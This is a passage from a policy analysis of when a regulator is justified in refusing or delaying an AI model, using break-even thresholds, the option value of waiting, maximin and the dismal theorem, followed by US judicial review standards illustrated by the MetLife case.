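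### Arguing that the danger exceeds the threshold

Cass Sunstein, who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defended break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). Officials often cannot say what a benefit is worth, but they may know it is worth at least a certain amount, because they can estimate a lower bound or have priced something similar. If that amount exceeds the break-even threshold, they can go ahead without settling on a single figure.

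The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner are much more critical of break-even analysis. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), they argue that an agency cannot judge whether a benefit exceeds the threshold without some idea of how large the benefit is. An agency that claims the benefit passes the test therefore has an estimate, however rough, and should publish it so that others can criticise it and the agency can improve it as evidence arrives. If the agency publishes only the threshold, outsiders have no estimate to correct, and the agency has less reason to collect better data for the next rule.

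This objection is strongest when the threshold falls within the range of plausible estimates. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 percent. If experts' estimates of p run from 0.1 to 5 percent, some fall below the threshold, and the regulator has to say which estimates it believes. If they run from 1 to 5 percent, all of them exceed the threshold, and the regulator can refuse the model without choosing among them. The prison rule was like this second case. For AI, whether the regulator has to choose depends on the type of danger. Tests can sometimes show that a model would increase losses from hospital break-ins by at least a certain amount. But estimates for an AI system escaping human control differ so widely that many thresholds will fall within their range.

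Even then, the threshold changes what the two sides have to argue about. Suppose a regulator refuses a model because it might help terrorists make a biological weapon, and the threshold is 0.4 percent. The regulator already agrees that an attack is unlikely, so the developer has to argue that the chance is below 1 in 250, or that the regulator has the wrong B, e or L. The regulator would need more than the horror of an attack to support its case. It would need evidence about how many groups might try, which steps they now fail at, how much the model helped novices with those steps in trials, and how often a group that completed them would cause an outbreak. These estimates are all uncertain, but experts can give reasons for them that other experts can dispute.

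A regulator could follow Masur and Posner's advice without giving up the threshold. It could publish p*, its own range for p, and the reasons for both, and state what new evidence would change its mind. But a regulator that writes "about 1 percent" rather than "credible and serious" invites a developer to demand the calculation behind the number, so officials who expect to be sued may prefer to publish less.

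### The share of the risk that refusal removes

The least familiar number in the formula, e, may also be the hardest to defend, because it depends on what everyone else does after the refusal, including rivals who are close behind and thieves who may already have copied the model.

The figures in the worked example could arise if the model were on sale for two years before something better replaced it, with the danger spread evenly over that time. A refusal would then remove half the risk if no rival could match the model for a year, but only a tenth if a rival released an equal model after about ten weeks.

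The rival's date is itself a forecast. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after it is first demonstrated, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors would find the capability worth acquiring. On this account, e shrinks over the course of any single refusal, so a regulator should expect a long refusal to do less good in its later months than in its first.

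But B shrinks too. When a rival releases an equal model, customers can switch to it, and most of the benefits that the refusal was denying them return. If the rival arrives after ten weeks instead of a year, the forgone benefits might fall from $10 billion to about $2 billion. The threshold would then be:

p* = $2 billion / (0.1 × $5,000 billion) = 0.4 percent

This is the same as before. The rise to 2 percent in the earlier calculation came from changing e but not B. That would be right only if customers could not switch or if a rival could not supply the lost benefits, such as a national lead in AI. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of anyone who argues in a submission that competitors are only weeks behind when discussing the danger, but that the refused model is irreplaceable when discussing the benefits.

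The regulator also has to choose what to compare refusal with. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models match top virologists, or to about 0.4 percent if they do but strong safeguards are in place. Suppose that only one model has this ability, that blocking it for a year would cost $10 billion, and that the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, or $10 million for each of 100,000 deaths. Refusal is then justified only if it lowers the annual risk by at least one percentage point. It would lower the risk by 1.2 points compared with releasing the model without safeguards, which is enough, but by only about 0.1 point compared with releasing it with strong safeguards.

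| Situation | Risk that refusal removes | Value of that reduction | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without new safeguards is the only alternative | 1.2 points | $12 billion | Yes |
| The government could require strong safeguards instead | 0.1 points | $1 billion | No |
| Another model on sale already has the ability | Almost none | Almost nothing | No |

The refusal passes only in the first situation. However, safeguards would have their own costs, and a government might not be able to put them in place in time. The table also understates the losses, since an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people might kill millions. If the average toll were a million deaths, the values would be ten times higher and the refusal would roughly break even against strong safeguards.

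A partial refusal can lower the threshold p*. If a regulator lets vetted hospitals and security firms use a model but keeps it from the public, B may fall by a larger proportion than e. For example, if restricted access preserves 80 percent of the benefits but restores a fifth of the risk that a full refusal would remove, B falls from $10 billion to $2 billion and e from 0.5 to 0.4, so the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.1 percent. A regulator that calculates p* only for a complete ban may therefore reject a partial refusal that would have been worth its cost.

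### How large a loss to assume

L varies more than any other quantity in the formula. A cyberattack might cost $10 billion and a severe pandemic $50 trillion, so the break-even probability is 5,000 times higher for the cyberattack. Whoever chooses the disaster can therefore choose the result, which gives a regulator that wants to refuse a model a reason to use the worst event it can imagine, and the developer a reason to use the worst that has already happened.

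Larger losses are usually less likely, so a fair comparison has to change both the loss and its probability. It would be a mistake to compare the threshold for a disaster that kills ten million people with experts' probability estimates for one that costs $1 billion. A regulator can instead consider several sizes of disaster, estimate p and e separately for each, and add up the expected losses that the refusal would prevent. The refusal is worth its cost if the total exceeds B, even if no single disaster reaches its own threshold.

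Lesser incidents may add a good deal to that total. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND considered AI disasters of many sizes in an October 2025 report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page says the report examines "what must be true" for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. This is break-even reasoning applied to a range of policies, and refusal could be one form of prevention. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, says the report based its scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest would fall well short of a national catastrophe.

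Jackson expects such incidents to become a normal part of life with AI, because people are adding unpredictable software to systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. If so, a regulator that considers only catastrophes will set its threshold too high, because it leaves out the ordinary damage that a refusal would also prevent. But Jackson mainly recommends resilience, meaning the ability to withstand incidents and recover from them. A country with spare power stations, good backups and well-stocked hospitals would lose less in any given disaster, so its L would be smaller and its p* higher. Preparing well for AI disasters would therefore make it harder to justify refusing a model, and rightly, since releasing it would be less dangerous.

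Even a small risk can carry a large expected loss if the possible harm is great enough. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider events that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war) and get at least a 17 percent chance of one such event, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is the same in every decade. They conclude that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

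Shulman and Thornley then propose precautions such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories. They estimate that the programme would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth about $1.8 trillion, more than four times the cost, without counting foreigners or future generations. The programme would break even if it lowered the risk by a little over 0.02 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley admit that their probabilities are rough, but say "It often suffices that the risks exceed some low value".

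The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion by a different method in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*. If people value their lives at $10 million, they should each be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the model's scenarios, again without valuing future generations. The result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford article about the work, presents it as a case for moving money from the AI race to safety research.

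Neither calculation shows that a government should refuse any particular model. Masks and vaccines protect people whichever model, laboratory or state causes a pandemic, so they remain useful even if a rival launches its own product. A refusal protects people only from the risk that one model adds. The probabilities also cover all of AI over many years. Ord's 10 percent for a century comes to about 1 percent per decade, and a regulator would still have to decide how much of that risk comes from the model under review.

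Making L as large as possible does not remove that difficulty. Suppose the feared event would kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. At $10 million a life, L is $3,400 trillion, about a hundred times the country's annual output. With a B of $10 billion and an e of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.0006 percent, or 1 in 170,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical groups put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and 0.12 percent respectively, which is about 0.3 percent and 0.0016 percent a year if spread evenly. If the model accounts for a tenth of one year's risk, the worried group would still refuse it and the sceptical group would still release it. It is also unclear whether money values mean anything for a loss this large.

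### Calculating the threshold for doing nothing

A regulator can apply the same formula to an approval. If a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to justify refusing a model, a regulator that approves it has in effect judged the chance to be lower than that. Livermore, in an essay published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes a new kind of review to make US agencies examine the cost of inaction as well.

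Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review led by OIRA. OIRA staff and a group drawn from other agencies would list catastrophic risks, ask the public for ideas at least once, and look for measures whose benefits justify their costs. They could consider research subsidies and new legislation as well as rules. Livermore thinks years of neglect have left a backlog of risks that would take a large initial effort to clear. Regular updates could follow.

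OIRA has done something similar before. Under George W. Bush, its head, John Graham, sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to consider rules they had not proposed. In one of the first, in 2001, he asked the health department to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fats, and the department issued it in 2003. Under Barack Obama, OIRA had agencies search their existing rules for ones worth changing. In a prompt letter about AI, OIRA might tell the Commerce Department that limits on a certain class of models would be worth their cost if the chance of a disaster was above 0.4 percent, and ask the department to explain why it thought the chance was lower.

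Livermore believes that better methods would achieve little without such a change in procedure. He accepts that discounting can make a distant catastrophe look trivial, and that adding up the value of each life lost does not capture the end of all future lives. But many precautions would pass a cost-benefit test even with the present methods, if someone carried one out. Phillips-Robins's call for reasons in words alongside the figures fits well with this proposal, because a prompt letter that contained only a threshold would be open to Masur and Posner's objection.

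The practical obstacles are money and politics. Livermore describes OIRA as chronically underfunded and says Congress would need to pay for the extra staff. The 2025 orders have since given the office more work, and a president who wants fewer rules is unlikely to ask it to look for missing ones. A review could still influence such an administration if it identified cheap measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, that reduce the danger from every model and therefore the need to refuse any of them.

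## Extreme losses, irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A break-even threshold is useful only if a regulator can tell whether the chance of catastrophe is above it. Some economists and lawyers think a government can justify refusing a model even when nobody can tell. They argue that the possible loss is too large to risk, that officials should guard against the worst case, or that officials could learn more by waiting before they allow an irreversible step. The argument for waiting is the strongest, but it supports only a temporary refusal.

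### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes has no upper limit, which would make ordinary cost-benefit analysis unreliable. He called this result the dismal theorem. His main example was climate change, but he also listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so disasters that might be comparable in the worst case. The theorem has three main assumptions:

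- An extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people become poorer.
- Nothing known in advance limits how bad the disaster could be.
- Analysts do not know how widely the possible outcomes vary, and they have only limited data from which to estimate it.

Because there are few data on extreme events, analysts have to allow for outcomes varying much more than the record suggests. This produces a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. Monthly changes in share prices also have fat tails. Phillips-Robins calculates that if they followed a bell curve, the largest monthly rise in the US market since 1871 would have been about 16 percent, rather than the actual 50 percent.

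A simplified example shows how the expected loss can grow without limit. Suppose an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. The analyst multiplies the dollar's value in each disaster by the probability of that disaster.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Probability if it falls slowly | Product | Probability if it falls quickly | Product |
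|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

The products add up to about 1.1 if the probability falls quickly, but if it falls slowly they become 1 + 10 + 100 and so on, and the total grows without limit. People should then be willing to give up almost everything they have for a small reduction in the risk. A regulator who took this literally would refuse any model that might conceivably cause such a disaster, however useful it was.

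Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, rejected the idea that an extra dollar could be worth an unlimited amount. On that assumption, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision was 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. He also looked for fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The frequency of falls dropped too quickly as their size increased to produce an unlimited expected loss, unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally find. This is weak evidence about AI, because records of wars and recessions in countries that survived them cannot show how likely extinction is.

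Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed that the expected loss is finite if the value of an extra dollar has any upper limit. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. He added that the money to prevent different catastrophes comes from the same income, so a society that would pay 10 percent of its income to prevent any one of 12 catastrophes can't pay that much for each of them.

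Weitzman had already used an upper limit himself, but thought it only moved the problem. The answer then depends on how much civilisation is worth compared with yearly consumption, which nobody knows. He valued an ordinary human life at roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption, and presumed that the figure for civilisation was much higher. He calculated that at 1,000 times, people would give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The same formula gives 33 percent for a multiple of 100 and 98 percent for 10,000. In a later reply to his critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

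For a regulator, the most damaging objection is Nordhaus's point that the theorem does not compare policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their size would be irrelevant to the choice between policies. Similarly, refusing one AI model leaves the danger from all the others in place, and it may remove a tool that could have helped stop a pandemic. If the expected loss is unlimited whether or not the regulator refuses the model, the theorem can't show which choice is better.

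The theorem also doesn't apply to dangers whose harm has an obvious limit, such as attacks on hospital networks. Weitzman recommended deciding case by case how far existing knowledge limits the damage. He worried less about asteroids than about climate change, for example, because astronomers have a good idea of how often large ones hit the Earth. An AI system that escapes human control fits his assumptions better, since there is no record of such events and no agreed limit to the harm. That is a good reason not to treat a small, uncertain probability as zero, but a regulator can't use it to decide which model to refuse. Nordhaus's published reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), concludes that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

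### Rules for the worst case

Some versions of the precautionary principle let regulators consider costs. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. A regulator could follow that rule and still approve a model because refusing it would cost too much. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the stronger version, which demands action however uncertain the harm, "leads in no direction at all", because both regulation and inaction create risks.

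Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, still wants special precautions against catastrophes. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. A careful cost-benefit analysis could correct both mistakes. But he also appeals to Knightian uncertainty about probabilities, which such an analysis can't remove.

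When probabilities are missing, officials can follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term defect that went undetected in trials. Officials following maximin would reject the drug. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) concludes that the rule is usually a bad one for regulators, but identifies four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is likely enough or bad enough that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also support eliminating it. The other two involve fat tails or unknown probabilities. In those situations, Sunstein warns, eliminating a danger may also eliminate very large gains, including technological "miracles" that are as hard to predict as disasters.

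Refusing a model can also have a catastrophic worst case. Suppose officials fear that a model could help terrorists start a pandemic, while biologists think it could help them design a vaccine in time to stop one. The worst case is then a pandemic that the model made possible, if officials release it, or one that it would have stopped, if they refuse it. If each would kill ten million people, maximin gives officials no basis for choosing, and they have to ask which pandemic is more likely. Phillips-Robins adds that limiting the rule to plausible dangers does not avoid the problem, because officials need probabilities to decide what counts as plausible.

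The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006, based on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Officials would apply it only if they had no reliable probabilities, the alternatives could have unacceptable results, and they cared relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guaranteed. A model that wrote slightly better advertisements might meet the last condition, but one that greatly accelerated cancer research would not. The rule is therefore least useful when refusing a model would forgo large benefits, which is when a duty to count those benefits matters most.

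Sunstein has not settled the question either. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), an essay on regulating without probabilities, he asks decision theorists for help, a request he calls "mildly desperate".

### What a regulator can gain by waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wild area. A developer who leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after construction. If new information might change the decision, leaving the land alone has extra value, which economists call option value, because it keeps both choices open. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for someone who does not mind taking risks. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) applies the idea to regulation. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know too little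 about its size and likelihood, they should be willing to pay for the chance to prevent it later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could be on sale for two periods of six months. If it is safe, it is worth $10 billion to society in each period. If it is dangerous, it brings no benefits and causes one catastrophe costing $5,000 billion, whichever period it goes on sale in. The chance that it is dangerous is 0.3 percent. In billions of dollars, the expected value of releasing it now is:

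0.997 × 20 − 0.003 × 5,000 = 4.94

If the regulator had to decide now or never, it should allow the release. But suppose that during the first period researchers could carry out a test that always shows whether the model is dangerous. The regulator could then allow only a safe model to go on sale in the second period:

0.997 × 10 = 9.97

Waiting gives up about $10 billion of expected benefits but avoids an expected loss of $15 billion. Immediate release passes a cost-benefit test against a permanent ban, but it is still the wrong decision because waiting is worth twice as much. A regulator that compares only immediate release and a permanent ban will miss the better option of waiting.

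Real tests are imperfect. If the test never flags a safe model but catches only a share d of dangerous ones, waiting is worth:

9.97 − 15 × (1 − d)

This is more than 4.94 if d is above about 0.66, so waiting is better if the test catches at least about two thirds of the dangers. If it catches only half, waiting is worth about $2.5 billion and the regulator should allow the release now. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. With a test that catches 90 percent of dangers, waiting is better only if the test wrongly flags fewer than about 35 percent of safe models.

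The regulator therefore needs to know how good its tests are. It could find out by asking testers to examine models in which researchers have hidden a dangerous ability. This is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe, although tests may detect planted abilities more readily than natural ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin partly because, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, tests may not reveal everything a model can do and its abilities may improve afterwards.

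Option value lowers the threshold for holding back a model, but the regulator still needs a probability of danger. In this example, if the choice is now or never, the regulator should refuse the model when the chance of danger is above 0.4 percent. If a perfect test will be ready after one period, the regulator should wait when the chance is above 0.2 percent.

The argument is strongest when a release would be hard to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and no government can recall every copy. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can cut off access, although it can't undo an attack that has already happened. Refusals also cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients who needed a delayed drug. Pindyck notes a similar conflict in climate policy, where greenhouse gases stay in the air for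 a very long time but nobody can recover the money spent on insulating homes.

A limited release may be better than either waiting or releasing the model to everyone. Suppose the regulator lets only vetted customers use the model during the first period. Society keeps $4 billion of that period's benefits if the model is safe, and is exposed to a twentieth of the danger if it isn't. With a perfect test at the end of the period, the limited release is worth about $13.2 billion, compared with $10 billion for waiting.

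Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate instead of restricting models now. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect these measures to place a negligible burden on AI companies. A government with such powers could wait for better evidence before refusing a model. But preparation alone would not protect the public from a dangerous model whose developer was about to publish its weights.

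### Economic models of AI

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They assume that a new technology raises productivity growth in the industries that adopt it but may also cause a disaster. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, and some industries may be unable to return to the old technology afterwards. Society does not know at first whether the disaster will happen, but becomes more confident that it won't as time passes without one. For example, if people start with a 10 percent belief that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, their belief should fall to about 3.5 percent after five years without a disaster.

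Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, and usually at an increasing pace. If the possible damage is large, faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the damage grows as the technology improves. They also find that firms adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. These results support restricting AI in the industries where it could do the most harm, but they do not imply that a regulator should keep a model out of every industry.

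The value of waiting depends heavily on where the information comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as time passes. Joshua Gans (2025) instead assumes that they learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Researchers can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons before release, so a refusal gives them time to learn. But harm to users' mental health may appear only after months of conversations, so a refusal would postpone the evidence as well as the harm. Gan also describes 2026 work by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who allow for both kinds of learning and derive a speed limit that adapts over time.

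Charles Jones considers when to stop AI altogether in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. Society can stop at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. It should continue as long as:

growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

Jones estimates the right-hand side at about 6 for the United States today. The left-hand side is 10, so society should start. If the risk were 2 percent a year, it would be 5 and society should never start.

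As people become richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so eventually they should stop using AI. When to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years. People would then be about 55 times richer, but they would have run a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four or five years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 percent. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer, because the gains and losses are then both measured in years of life.

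This economic argument for a permanent stop concerns all AI, and refusing one model would end neither the growth nor the risk. Stopping might also be unsafe. Gan cites a 2026 study by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who show that faster technological development can lower the total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous.

Gan's model separates the danger that builds up each month while a capable model is in use from the danger created by each increase in capability. Slower capability progress spreads the same increases over more months, so by itself it increases the total danger. It helps only if researchers make progress on safety in the meantime.

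In Gan's main scenario, a developer initially gives 50 percent of its computing power to improving its models, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent over an 18-month period of rapid progress. If the developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, the chance falls to 51 percent. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and new capabilities are not delayed. If the initial chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan assumes the initial probabilities, so the results are better evidence about the value of early safety work than about the size of the danger.

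A refusal also takes services away from customers without necessarily adding to safety research, because the developer could use the spare computing power to build its next model sooner. On Gan's assumptions, a regulator should therefore require safety work during the delay.

### Robust decision making

Ziosi and colleagues, citing an international standard on risk assessment, say cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. They say it works poorly for public goods and for harms that nobody can quantify. They also criticise a common alternative, in which developers compare a new model's risk with that of earlier or rival models. Each new model may add too little risk for anyone to object, while the total keeps growing. Older industries often use absolute limits instead. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above 1 in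 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. But an AI regulator would need a credible estimate of the probability of harm to apply such a limit.

Ziosi and colleagues also mention robust decision making as an option, which does not require agreement on one probability. Planners who use it for climate and disaster risks test each option against many plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. The table below applies this idea to the invented model above, with a test that catches 90 percent of dangers and never flags a safe model. Values are in billions of dollars.

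| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait for the test | Refuse permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 18.5 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 4.9 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 3% | −130.6 | −5.3 | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice in only one row, but it falls at most $8.6 billion short of the best option, compared with up to $18.5 billion for a permanent refusal and $130.6 billion for an immediate release. Waiting is best whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.22 and 2 percent, so two experts whose estimates differed almost ninefold could still agree on it.

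The method still leaves some room for dispute about probabilities. If the analyst adds a row for a 10 percent chance of danger, waiting loses $41 billion in that row and a permanent refusal becomes the most robust choice. Someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and a developer and a regulator will probably disagree. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method largely untested for frontier AI. The Center for Progressive Reform acknowledges that decision science has no agreed way to analyse uncertain catastrophes, although it thinks the field has moved beyond the vague guidance that US agencies receive.

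### When a refusal should end

Option value justifies a refusal only while officials can still learn enough to make the delay worthwhile. Suppose the invented model passes the test that catches 90 percent of dangers. The remaining chance of danger is about 0.03 percent, an expected loss of $1.5 billion. A perfect second test could save at most that much, but keeping the model off the market for the second period would cost about $10 billion. The regulator should therefore allow the release, even though some danger remains.

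The same reasoning can support permanently refusing a model that fails the test, even if the model is probably safe. Suppose 20 percent of safe models also fail the test. A model that fails would have only about a 1.3 percent chance of being dangerous, but releasing it for the second period would lose $57 billion on average. The regulator should therefore refuse that version permanently, although the developer could fix it and apply again.

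Without a test that might change the decision, a regulator has to justify a refusal by the ordinary break-even comparison, counting the benefits lost over the model's whole commercial life. If it accepted maximin or a literal reading of the dismal theorem as grounds for permanent refusal without that comparison, it would have to refuse nearly all capable models, because no test can prove that the worst case is impossible for them.

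A temporary refusal should therefore specify which tests the regulator is waiting for, what result would allow the release, and when the refusal will end unless the regulator renews it. The regulator should be particularly careful about renewals, because leading models go out of date so quickly that two or three renewals could cost as much as a permanent refusal.

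## What US courts demand when an agency cannot put a number on a danger

If a US regulator refused a model, even for six months, the developer could normally ask a federal court to overturn the decision. The judge would ask whether the agency had legal authority, considered the relevant factors and explained its choice, but would not decide whether the model was dangerous or whether waiting was worth the cost. Judges have often let agencies act against dangers that nobody could quantify, but they have been much harder on agencies that ignored costs, skipped obvious alternatives or abandoned their own published standards without saying so.

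### The test and the record

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". This standard covers individual decisions as well as rules, so it would apply to the denial of a single licence, which the executive orders on cost-benefit analysis do not normally cover. Export controls are largely exempt from review under the Act.

The usual definition of an "arbitrary and capricious" decision comes from a 1983 Supreme Court case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, overlooks an important aspect of the problem, contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to count as a difference of opinion. In that case, Reagan administration officials had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new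 cars because they doubted that the belts would do much good. They lost because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. The test therefore also applies when an agency lifts a safety restriction, so a new administration would need reasons to reverse an earlier refusal of an AI model.

Judges normally look only at the record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. They ignore even better reasons that government lawyers think of later. A regulator could lose if it had excellent grounds for refusing a model but did not write them down.

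Judges do not enforce Order 12866, but any analysis an agency writes to comply with it goes into the record. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal regulation, said in *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012) that relying on a seriously flawed cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable.

### The MetLife case

One of the closest precedents for refusing a single AI model concerns a life insurer. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators. The council can place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. Like an AI regulator, the council has to judge how much one firm could contribute to a rare disaster. Supervision is milder than a refusal, because the company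 can keep selling its products.

The council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering designating the company. Staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014 the council voted 9 to 1 for designation and gave the company an explanation of about 300 pages. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal trial court in Washington cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). She accepted that her review was narrow, but found fault with how the council had handled the likelihood of financial distress at MetLife, the damage that distress would cause and the cost of designation.

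The council's 2012 guidance listed six categories of evidence and said that three of them, including a company's debts and its ability to raise cash quickly, would help assess how vulnerable the company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the council assumed distress and considered only its consequences. It argued that MetLife's reading of the law would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. That might have justified changing the guidance, but the council insisted that it had not done so. Collyer held that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and give reasons for it.

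Under the guidance, a threat also had to be severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. The council added up what other firms and investors had at stake. It noted, for example, that the holders of $30.6 billion of MetLife-backed securities "could sustain losses", but it did not estimate those losses. It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it listed every hospital that runs vulnerable software without estimating how many attacks might succeed or what damage they would do.

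The council had deliberately ignored what designation would cost MetLife. The statute lists ten factors, none of which is cost, and adds any other "risk-related factors" the council deems appropriate. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court had held a year earlier that the word "appropriate" normally requires considering cost. She also accepted that cost could be related to risk, because billions of dollars in new expenses might make MetLife more likely to get into financial trouble. In a footnote she cited Order 12866 as evidence that administrations had long weighed costs, although the order covers rules, not individual decisions like this one.

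The council replied that nobody could know the costs yet, because the Federal Reserve had not written the standards MetLife would have to meet. Collyer rejected this because the council, when it made the designation, had said that the law did not require it to weigh costs at all, rather than postponing the question.

The reasoning about cost is the weakest part of the ruling. The statute seems to leave the choice of extra factors to the council, and Congress mentioned cost explicitly in other parts of the same Act. The link between cost and risk is also harder to make for AI, because a refusal might leave a developer with less money for safety research but would not usually make the refused model more dangerous. Still, Collyer's broader point applies to any refusal. An agency that never looks at the costs cannot know whether its decision does more harm than good.

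The Treasury announced an appeal within days, according to *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, a memo by the law firm Dechert. The Trump administration and MetLife agreed to drop the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on the case and other judges don't have to follow the ruling.

### How the council rewrote its guidance

The council has since changed its guidance twice and proposed a third change.

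| Guidance | Assess the likelihood of distress? | Must benefits justify costs? | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Yes, as Collyer read it | No | Significant damage to the economy |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the economy |
| 2023 | No | No | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the economy |

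The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the proposed cost test is consistent with both the 2019 guidance and the MetLife ruling. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), issued under the Biden administration, removed the tests of cost and likelihood. Because the council made this change openly, it could not have lost a later case merely for departing from its earlier guidance, but a judge who agreed with Collyer might still have required it to consider cost.

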